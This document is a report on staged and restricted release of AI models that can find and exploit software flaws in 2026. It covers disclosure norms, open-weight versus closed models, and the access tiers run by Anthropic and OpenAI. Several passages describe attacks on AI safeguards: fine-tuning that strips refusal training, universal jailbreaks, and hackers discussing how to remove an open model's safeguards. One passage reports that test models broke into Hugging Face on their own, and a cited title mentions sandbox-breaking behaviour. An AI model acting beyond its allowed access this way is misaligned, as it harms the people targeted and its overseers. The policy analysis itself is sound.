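# Staged release of dual-use AI capabilities and the limits of voluntary restraint

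## What staged release is and why it returned in 2026

Staged release means giving access to an AI model, or to one of its abilities, to successive groups of people rather than to everyone at once. Developers use it when they judge an ability to be dual-use, meaning useful for both protection and attack. Since the spring of 2026, the ability in question has been finding and exploiting software flaws. On 7 April the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model unusually skilled at this work, and gave it to selected partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, instead of the public. This was voluntary restraint, a developer's own choice to withhold or delay release. How much such restraint can achieve is disputed, since rival developers may soon reach the same ability and some of them publish models that anyone can download.

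### The life of a software flaw

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an outsider can abuse. One that Anthropic's researchers found with the new model had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years and let anyone crash an OpenBSD server by sending it a couple of pieces of data. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, found what appears to be the fix, dated 25 March 2026, which adds a short check on incoming data.

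An attacker who finds such a flaw writes an exploit, a working method of abusing it, and uses it. A defender who finds one writes a patch, the change that removes the flaw, then tests it, ships it and waits for users to install it. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Oracle's Gambit* that the attacker's sequence is shorter, so a defender with no compensating advantage will finish later. Much of the defender's delay comes at the end. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability hunters, points out that a flaw is fixed for users only once the update is on their own devices. Shipping the patch also helps the attacker, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw.

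Attackers and defenders find flaws in the same way, so nobody can build a tool that finds them only for defenders. Even writing exploits has legitimate uses. Project Zero (2019) publishes demonstration code partly because it helps network administrators decide which patches to install first and helps security staff test their defences. Mythos Preview stood out most at writing exploits. Anthropic had asked an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to exploit flaws in the Firefox 147 browser, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits and got partway in 29 further cases. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already patched all of these flaws in version 148, so the exploits could have harmed only people who had not yet updated, though there are many such people at any given time.

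### Coordinated disclosure

Security researchers faced a smaller version of the release problem long before AI developers did. Someone who finds a flaw in a company's product has knowledge that would help both the company and its attackers. The customary solution is coordinated disclosure, once better known as responsible disclosure, in which the finder warns the company privately and publishes the details later.

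For a long time, vendors decided how long to wait before a flaw's details were published. Project Zero's researchers had worked that way for over a decade before the team existed, and they found that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. They therefore set a 90-day deadline, which became the industry's norm. Under Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, if a vendor ships a patch on day 47, for example, the team waits 30 days and publishes the details on day 77, so that users have time to install the patch. If there is no patch by day 90, the team generally publishes the details anyway, though a vendor that is nearly ready can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets 7 days. By July 2025, the team had recorded 2,131 flaws under the 90-day rule and had published only 95 without a patch.

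Project Zero defended publishing unfixed flaws by arguing that a typical report describes one link in the chain a real attack needs, and that anyone skilled enough to supply the other links could probably have found a comparable flaw unaided. That argument was reasonable while the skill was scarce, but it is weaker if a model can supply the missing links.

Landolt and colleagues name three conditions that the custom depends on. Attackers must not already know of the flaw, vendors must patch it faster than others rediscover it, and turning a patch into an exploit must take long enough for users to update. AI makes all three harder to meet. Silvanovich (2026) announced a new policy for Project Zero in *Policy and Disclosure*, calling the old timetable "clearly insufficient" and writing that it is reasonable, if imperfect, to assume attackers need no time to turn a patch into an exploit. If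 so, the 30-day grace period for installing patches protects nobody and may lead users to think the flaw is still secret. Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year.

### Open weights, closed models and the steps between

Developers release or withhold an AI model mainly by releasing or withholding its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. A closed model stays on servers its developer controls, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface (API). Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, prefer "open-weight" to "open-source" because most developers who publish weights keep back the training data or part of the code, which others would need to rebuild the model from scratch. The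 missing material matters little for misuse, since the weights alone are enough to run and adapt the model.

A developer who publishes a model's weights can no longer see what people do with the model. It can issue a corrected version, but it cannot withdraw the copies already in circulation or make anyone adopt the new one. It also cannot rely on its safeguards, the refusal training and filters meant to stop harmful use, because a user can undo them with modest further training, known as fine-tuning. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safeguards this way by accident. A licence may forbid certain uses, but it can be hard to enforce. Chinese military researchers, for example, allegedly used Meta's open-weight models although Meta's terms ruled out military purposes.

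*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) argues that "how-to" knowledge has no halfway point at which a developer could publish enough of a system for good uses but too little for bad ones. Microsoft researchers tried something similar with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies they feared would be offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. The model was unusable without that code, but users could find a substitute online and then use the model in full.

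Shevlane's alternative is to lend out the tool and keep the information. Under structured access the user works with the model at arm's length, much as a keycard opens some rooms of a building and leaves others locked. This takes two sorts of control. Use controls settle who may use the model and for what, whether through the model's own training or through procedures such as vetting. Modification controls stop the user from altering or copying the model so as to escape the use controls, and they are far easier to maintain when the user never holds a copy. Shevlane's early example was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered from 2020 to approved users through an interface. (OpenAI had commercial motives as well.)

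*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges several release options on a scale from total secrecy to total openness. The table follows that scale and gives vetted access its own row because so much of release practice in 2026 depends on it.

| Option | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing; they may not know the model exists | Everything | DeepMind's Gopher |
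| Vetted users, on the developer's servers | Use the model if the developer approves them | Refuse, monitor and cut off each user | GPT-3 at first |
| Public access, on the developer's servers | Use the model through a website or API, sometimes fine-tune it | Filter, monitor, limit and suspend accounts; change or retire the model | ChatGPT |
| Downloadable weights | Run, copy and modify the model | Set licence terms, which are hard to enforce | Meta's OPT-175B |
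| Fully open | Also inspect the data and code, and rebuild the model | Very little | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

Solaiman's scale lists staged release as a separate level, next to full closure. It may be easier to think of it as moving down the table, with pauses for the developer to check for problems. Developers can't reverse the release of weights, and it can happen earlier than planned. In 2022 Stability AI hosted its image generator Stable Diffusion first and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. Solaiman also warns that vetting works poorly for downloads, since approved recipients can pass copies to their friends.

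### GPT-2

The best-known early case is GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI had trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) warned that people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller model, withheld the full one, and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". It had no schedule for releasing the rest, and introduced the idea of staged release in an update that May.

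OpenAI then released GPT-2 in increasing sizes, with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May and 774 million in August. The full version followed on 5 November, as Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) reported. In the meantime, OpenAI let four research institutions study the larger versions under legal agreements or through a secure interface.

OpenAI had conceded in February that others could reproduce its work, and by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. One replicator was Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), Leahy reported spending about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros, along with a great deal of computing time donated by Google, and promised to publish the model on 1 July unless someone gave a convincing reason not to. After talking with other researchers,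 Leahy withheld it, explaining in an *Addendum* that even an imperfect copy might help someone build a better one faster. Gokaslan and Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling, reached the opposite conclusion. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues estimated the cost of training at about $50,000 and reasoned that, because so many others could do the same, publishing would help people who were building detectors. They released their weights in August, about two months before OpenAI released its own.

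During the nine months, researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten, and the three larger sizes scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. The small gain between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that fine-tuning could make GPT-2 write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI built a detector that recognised the model's text about 95% of the time, which was not accurate enough to rely on alone. OpenAI also saw "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

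That last finding deserves some caution. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI had monitored public forums, where people who discussed misusing GPT-2 showed little technical understanding and had largely lost interest by mid-May. The report acknowledges that states and sophisticated criminals do not plan in such forums. A lack of misuse could mean that the delay worked or that the model was never very dangerous.

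*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described the response of academic language researchers in the first days as largely negative, with complaints that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was courting the press. Others granted that the staged release had some value as a rehearsal. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staging had done little for a model so easy to replicate but might set a useful precedent (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019).

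The digital-rights group EFF criticized OpenAI for showing the full model to journalists before academics and for listing risks instead of rigorously assessing them. It also rejected the comparison with responsible disclosure, in which a security researcher warns a vendor, the vendor writes a patch, and the researcher publishes within a reasonable time. With fake news there was no vendor to warn and nothing to patch, and OpenAI had given no date for publication.

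### The return of the practice

That analogy fits software flaws much better. When a model finds a flaw in Firefox, someone can report it to Mozilla, and delaying the model's release by a few weeks can give Mozilla time to fix it. This is the simplest explanation for why staged release, which had seemed slightly theatrical in 2019, returned in 2026 with more support. Anthropic said it created Project Glasswing, which gives partners access to Mythos Preview, because such abilities would soon spread to less careful people and the software industry needed time to prepare.

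The evidence of danger was also better. This time Willison believed Anthropic's claim that its model was too dangerous to release, though he remarked that such claims are a good way to create buzz. He was persuaded in part because people with no stake in Anthropic's publicity had noticed the change themselves. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the Linux kernel, said that AI-written security reports had gone from worthless to real within about a month. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, was spending hours a day on them.

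The analogy still fails in two respects. First, a patch removes a flaw but not the ability to find others, and programmers keep writing new ones. Staging can therefore give defenders a head start on attackers, but it can't permanently remove the risk as a patch does for a single flaw. Second, EFF's complaint about the missing date also applies to Mythos Preview. Anthropic said that it had no plans to make that model generally available and hoped to offer others of its class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs, but it did not say when.

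The year's main dates in the finding and disclosure of flaws are these:

- **6 March:** Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*, report that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of them of high severity.
- **7 April:** Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and restricts it to the partners of Project Glasswing.
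- **2 November:** Anthropic (2026) counts 5,087 vulnerabilities that it has reported to 680 open-source projects, and knows of patches for 629.
- **13 November:** Project Zero announces shorter deadlines, which Arghire (2026), in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*, gives as 60 days from February 2027 and 30 from January 2028.
- **16 November:** Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces a cut from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, effective in 2027 according to Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*.

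## The case for giving defenders access first

Anthropic and OpenAI make much the same argument for restricted access, in which only approved users may run a model, and only on the developer's servers. They argue that attackers will soon have AI that can find and exploit software flaws, whatever any single developer does. Defenders who get it sooner can repair their software before attackers catch up, and a developer can keep most attackers out in the meantime by choosing who uses its model. This is a case for staged release only because the ability is expected to spread. If it were not, a worried developer could simply withhold the model.

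### The argument

Anthropic did not train Claude Mythos Preview to break into computers. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, explains that the skill emerged as the model got better at reasoning about code and working without help. Every large developer is trying to improve those general abilities, so their models should also develop this skill, even without being trained for it.

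Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026) gave no figure for how soon such abilities would spread. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and could release them without safeguards against misuse. Some rivals seem to have reached that level before December, the start of that period. In September OpenAI gave one of its models the highest cyber risk rating it had ever assigned, and by early November Google was offering vetted defenders its own frontier model without cyber restrictions. Both companies limited access, as Anthropic had. A model this strong with no safeguards, the more alarming part of the forecast, would probably have to come from a developer that publishes its weights.

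Early access can help defenders because much dangerous code is old. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching it. If a large share of the world's serious flaws are old ones that earlier tools missed, defenders can fix many of them before attackers get the better tool, leaving fewer to find. Anthropic also wants companies to run such models on new code before they ship it, and hopes that this will give defenders a permanent advantage.

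A one-off clearance of existing flaws is more plausible than a permanent advantage, which would require defenders to keep patching as fast as models find flaws. By June, Anthropic was reporting that the slow step had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. It promised to shift its support towards that work, and many of its partners were using the model to write patches. CyberScoop reported a joint warning from the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP, three bodies that advise on computer security. They expected attackers with AI to find and exploit flaws faster than defenders could patch them, and thought organisations "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term. An Anthropic draft that leaked before the launch made a similar prediction, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. These warnings support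 giving defenders some time, but also suggest that a few months may be too little.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (August 2026) makes the same case. Anthropic had begun with the few organisations whose failure would hurt the most people, while OpenAI wanted to reach trusted defenders everywhere before attackers could use AI at scale. OpenAI accepted that models with fewer safeguards would bring extra risk.

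A developer can limit access in the meantime if it keeps the weights on its own servers, but it cannot control other routes to the same ability, such as a rival's model or a stolen copy. Willison, an independent developer to whom Anthropic had not given access, still thought that extra time for trusted teams was a reasonable trade-off. But he hoped that OpenAI would join the project, because its GPT-5.4 already had a strong reputation for finding vulnerabilities and stronger models were on the way.

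### What the model could do

Mythos Preview could often link separate flaws into the chain needed for a real attack. It wrote a browser exploit that combined four vulnerabilities and escaped two sandboxes, the sealed-off areas where the browser and the operating system run untrusted code. In the Linux kernel, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reported finding more bugs in a couple of weeks than in the rest of his life.

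Those are Anthropic's own accounts, but government bodies in Britain and the United States also tested the model, and Mosk reports their results. The UK AI Security Institute used capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level exercises, which no model could solve a year earlier. The institute also simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, which anyone could use, averaged 16.

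The simulated network had no active defenders to notice odd activity or disconnect a machine, so the test is better evidence of the danger to a poorly guarded company than to a bank with a full security team.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models with ExploitBench, which measures the share of attack goals a model reaches when developing working exploits in a controlled setting. Mythos Preview scored 57.2, against 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8, their makers' best public models at the time. Anthropic had released Opus 4.8 on 28 May, seven weeks after it restricted Mythos Preview, so a wide gap remained even after the public had received two newer versions of Opus. The gap was narrower on an academic benchmark of 898 real vulnerabilities, where Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 and GPT-5.5 for 120.

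Mythos Preview was clearly ahead, but other models were close behind. The case for holding it back is strongest for its ability to write exploits and complete long attacks. The case is weaker for its ability to find flaws, since Opus 4.6 had already found 22 in Firefox while on general release.

### Anthropic's stages

Anthropic started with companies whose software nearly everyone relies on. The twelve names on its April list were Anthropic itself; the platform and cloud companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the chip and network makers NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. All of them could use the model to search their own systems and open-source code for flaws, and many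 of the partners had been doing so for several weeks before the announcement.

Anthropic promised these users up to $100 million in credits. Once the credits ran out, they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text). Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security. Of this, $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to two security initiatives, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation. Anthropic also promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned.

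The choice of partners left many people out. All twelve were headquartered in the United States, as Mosk notes, and Anthropic's existing terms barred companies based in or controlled from China and Russia. Independent bug bounty researchers could use only public models. Organisations spent the next two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

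On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water, health care and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need such tools. But a general release would have to wait for safeguards that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

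One week later, on 9 June, Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 generally available. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, with safeguards that Anthropic now considered robust enough for general release. Separate AI systems called classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to train a rival model on Fable 5's outputs (distillation). When a classifier flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user sees a notice of the switch. In early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic gave the organisations that already had Mythos Preview access to Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted, at less than half the price.

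Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Anthropic went from having no adequate safeguards to releasing a public version in under three months. A week before the June release, Anthropic had called it a major challenge to make safeguards both strong and precise. The release is easier to reconcile with that statement because Anthropic gave up some precision in Fable 5, tuning the classifiers so cautiously that they also catch harmless requests. As a result, according to Anthropic's document on the models' safety tests, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. The public got a model that was better for most purposes but, as long as the classifiers worked, offered little of the ability that had caused concern.

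Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June under a US government order. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that both returned on 1 July with a new classifier.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes an intermediate form of access, introduced on 21 August. The risk is greatest when users can steer a model directly, so Anthropic began to offer some customers only the model's results. A company that uses Claude Security, a code-scanning product, can have Mythos 5 search its code and receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but it cannot ask the model for an exploit. Anthropic is building the model into other firms' security products in the same way. This goes further than Shevlane's idea of lending out the tool and keeping the information, because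 the customer never handles the tool. A list of unfixed flaws would still help an attacker, so the arrangement depends on customers scanning only code they own. Anthropic also announced $35 million in credits for open-source security.

Later models have followed the June pattern. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported on 1 September that Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners. In October Anthropic opened a much larger Cyber Verification Program with three levels of access and moved the Glasswing members to the highest level. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, again describes two versions of one model. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, while organisations working on security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2.

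Fable 5.2, the public version, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Mythos 5.2, the restricted version, scored 76.3% on the cybersecurity benchmark CyScenarioBench, up from 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

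### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI relied on vetting applicants from the start, and trained special models for those it approved. The first of 2026 was GPT-5.4-Cyber, in April. Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* says it refused legitimate security work less often and was open only to members of the Trusted Access for Cyber programme.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched Daybreak, a wider security programme, in May. C# Corner's *OpenAI Unveils “Daybreak”* lists three levels of access at that point. Ordinary users had GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, verified defenders had the same model with looser safeguards, and teams that carry out authorised break-ins could apply for GPT-5.5-Cyber.

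On 10 August OpenAI replaced these levels with two tiers above ordinary use, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Filters around a model can block a request, or the model itself can refuse because of its training. Blue removed the filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading general model at the time, but left the trained refusals in place. Red added GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol trained further to refuse less and to do better at some specialised tasks.

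OpenAI measured the effect with a set of advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together or getting past a login check. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue members. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

Despite these figures, GPT-5.6-Cyber did not consistently beat Sol, the model it came from, in OpenAI's tests of hacking skill. It did better on ExploitGym, which tests turning known flaws into exploits, but Sol did better on ExploitBench under the standard turn limit and on a test of finding flaws and writing them up. Much of what Red members gain is a model that refuses less. Most of the skill is already in the public model, so the restriction works only as well as that model's refusals and filters.

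OpenAI rated these models High for cyber ability under its Preparedness Framework, its internal policy for matching safety precautions to risk. On 1 September it announced that its next model, Astra, was the first to reach the top rating, Critical. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Fried, 2026) quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, as saying that Astra could find unknown flaws and exploit them "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". In a test built around 20 high-severity vulnerabilities, Astra found two zero-days, flaws with no patch yet, and used them in its attack.

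OpenAI responded by releasing Astra to the public without its strongest cyber functions. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reports that a small group of "alpha testers" got full access, including the US government and companies in the trusted access programme. OpenAI declined to name the companies. In one evaluation, Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would block some legitimate defensive work and warned that false alarms could interrupt tasks unrelated to security.

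Astra was also some weeks late, because OpenAI had paused training after models it was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Vetting customers would not have prevented that attack, since the models carried it out on their own. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards for the test and believes they would have stopped the break-in. The case for restricted access is mainly about human attackers, and the restrictions offer much less protection against a model that acts without instructions.

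GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's fourth cyber model of the year, followed on 5 November and went first to a select group within Daybreak Red. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown high-severity vulnerabilities in Firefox and to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. The 948 total is more than five times the number exploited in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI planned to extend the model to all Red customers within weeks.

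Restricting these models is also good business, which gives developers a reason to favor the argument for restriction but doesn't make that argument wrong. Forlini notes that OpenAI regards defensive security as a critical source of revenue. In August, the company hired a chief revenue officer from the security software industry. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a partner scheme that lets approved security firms build its cyber models into their own products and services.

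Google has now adopted a similar arrangement. It had earlier promoted a small, cheap model that companies could run repeatedly over large codebases. Shao reports that Google's Fairwind Program now gives vetted defenders Gemini 4 Argon, one of the company's most capable models, without the cyber restrictions.

### Vetting and record-keeping

By late November, Anthropic and OpenAI each had several tiers of access above ordinary public use. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's Daybreak help page.

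| Tier | Who can apply | What it is for | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense | Organisations, and individuals on paid plans | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | Photo ID or business registration; description of the work; multi-factor login |
| Anthropic: Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Also proof of security work, staff background checks and company-controlled devices |
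| Anthropic: Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Break-in tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Also an in-depth review with the US government |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations, and adults on paid plans | Defensive work, with fewer refusals on some models | Identity and intended use; a physical security key for individuals |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development, GPT-5.6-Cyber | Separate approval and stronger verification |
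| OpenAI: GPT-6 Cyber | Approved members of Daybreak Red | The same work with the newest cyber model | Another approval, and a check of the security set-up |

The lowest tiers are now fairly easy to enter. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications within two days, and the tier includes Mythos 5.2. A bug bounty hunter with a passport and a paid subscription can now apply for a stronger model than the one given to the twelve partners named at launch seven months earlier, although Anthropic still reserves exploit development for the higher tiers. OpenAI is more cautious with its best general models. Blue members get Astra only with standard safeguards, except for those in an early test that OpenAI began to expand in November.

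Vetting is strictest for work that most resembles an attack. A testing firm applying for Anthropic's Red Team tier must normally provide evidence that an outsider can confirm, such as an accreditation or public credit for discovering a vulnerability. However, applicants only have to attest that their own security controls are in place. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also gives grounds for rejecting organisations. One is the risk that someone could compel them to share their access. Another is that they mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, who might use the model for other purposes.

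Approved users may not freely share their access. OpenAI forbids Daybreak members to use their access to serve customers, and Anthropic requires a separate application for each service that a member sells. Both companies can withdraw access from members who break the rules.

Both companies also keep records. Anthropic introduced a rule in June to store all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, even for business customers, and promised not to train new models on the data. Some customers with an earlier exemption can still have nothing stored, and Anthropic is preparing a system that would run its automated checks on data held in the customer's own infrastructure. OpenAI monitors Daybreak use and does not exempt members from data retention by default. Projects with an exemption must set up a separate form of safety processing before using GPT-6 Cyber.

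Records matter because an attacker can split a job into many requests that each look innocent, and because safeguards can fail. A universal jailbreak is a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any request. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent all of them, so it aims to make them take enough time and effort that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

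## The case for wide release

Critics of restricted access mostly accept the forecast behind it, that the ability to find and exploit software flaws will soon spread. They conclude that withholding a model delays defenders more than well-funded attackers. A state or a rich criminal group that cannot get Anthropic's best model can use something else, while a volunteer who maintains a small program that thousands of companies rely on often has no alternative and must ask an AI developer for approval. Until access widens, a few AI companies choose who gets to repair software first.

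This view has broad support in the industry. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter arguing that attackers use advanced AI and defenders therefore need models of comparable ability. Eight of the eleven outside partners named at the launch of Project Glasswing signed it, so they evidently saw no conflict between taking early access to one closed model and defending open weights. The letter opposes a ban but does not ask any developer to publish a particular model. Many signatories sell chips, cloud services or applications, and would gain from cheap models.

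### Who can find a substitute

*Model Panic*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, argues that restricting access to a model only determines who can use a capability easily and who must find another route to it. Within weeks of the Glasswing announcement, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle reportedly got comparable results on the same code by running several older open-weight models together. The Japanese developer Sakana AI said its Fugu system, which also coordinates several models, matched Mythos and Fable. But the Vidoc and Aisle results prove less than R Street suggests, because searching code in which someone has just announced a serious flaw is easier than choosing where to look.

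R Street also thinks that restriction gives ground to China. In June, a US government order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for 18 days. A day after they went offline, the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight GLM 5.2 at roughly a fifth of the price of the leading American models. R Street argues that developers in Jakarta or Nairobi will use whatever is available. It adds that Beijing may soon limit foreign access to China's best models, and sees that as a reason for Americans to publish more of their own. It could equally be a reason to withhold them, because American restrictions work better if China, the other main source of substitutes, restricts access too.

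In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that few people could afford to run a model as large as Mythos Preview, even if someone published it. He guessed that it might have 8 trillion parameters and need about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at a cost of some $10,000 a day, though he warned readers not to take these estimates as ground truth. In his view, publishing such a model would give a better tool to the best attackers but not to the average teenager.

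The cost is less of a barrier than it seems, because hosting companies run open-weight models and spread the expense across many customers. Where it is a barrier, it also keeps out volunteer maintainers. Lambert's point makes publishing the weights seem less dangerous, but also less useful to the people it is supposed to help.

The argument from substitutes is most convincing for states and organised criminals. Casual attackers have less money and skill, and their main option is to trick a closed model into helping, until someone publishes a capable model they can use instead. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, points to thousands of "uncensored" open-weight models on the hosting site Hugging Face whose safeguards users have removed. R Street itself mentions that, within weeks of GLM 5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language platforms were discussing how to remove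 its safeguards.

A developer can also correct too much caution more easily than too much openness. It can widen access the following week, but it cannot recall weights it has already published, as Microsoft concedes in its letter.

### The marginal-risk test

How much harm a release does depends on what people could do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a test of marginal risk, which is the risk an open model adds beyond that of closed models and older technology. For example, if a chatbot gives information about a dangerous virus that Wikipedia already provides, the marginal risk is small even if the answer looks alarming.

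The test has six steps. The table shows how Kapoor and colleagues applied them to automated searches for software flaws.

| Step | Answer for automated searches, February 2024 |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Lone hackers, small groups or states use tools to find flaws |
| Existing risk | Attackers already have such tools, some of them free, and need only one flaw that works |
| Existing defences | Layers of security, defenders' own searches, rewards for people who report flaws |
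| Evidence that open models add risk | No known case of malicious users succeeding at this with an open model |
| Ease of defending | Defenders can use AI too, and have better access to their own systems |
| Uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep better tools and invest in using them; the balance between attack and defence does not shift dramatically |

They concluded that the marginal risk was low. Using the same test, they reached a different conclusion about fake sexual images of real people, where open models had already caused clear harm and good defences were hard to find. They also examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six.

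The low risk rating for software flaws should not be carried over to 2026, because the models are far better and the last row of the table may no longer hold. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would continue to have better tools than attackers, and staged release is meant to keep that true. If a developer published its strongest model on the first day, both sides would have the same tool, which would weaken the original reason for calling the risk low.

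The result also depends on the baseline. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers compared them with three Chinese open-weight models (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025), and the company concluded that its models were no more dangerous than what was already available. That is a sensible way to judge one release, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a series of small increases, each acceptable on its own, can add up to a large one. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available.

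The second baseline lets one careless developer lower the standard for all the others. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, some companies' safety policies already allow them to weaken their safeguards if a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones. GovAI doubts that companies can judge a rival's model accurately enough to do this safely.

Kapoor and colleagues did not intend the test to settle release decisions alone. It does not weigh the benefits of openness against the risks, and it cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. In this debate, it may be most useful for showing when restriction has stopped working. Once an open-weight model can do everything a closed one can, restricting the closed one protects hardly anyone and still inconveniences defenders.

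### Volunteer maintainers

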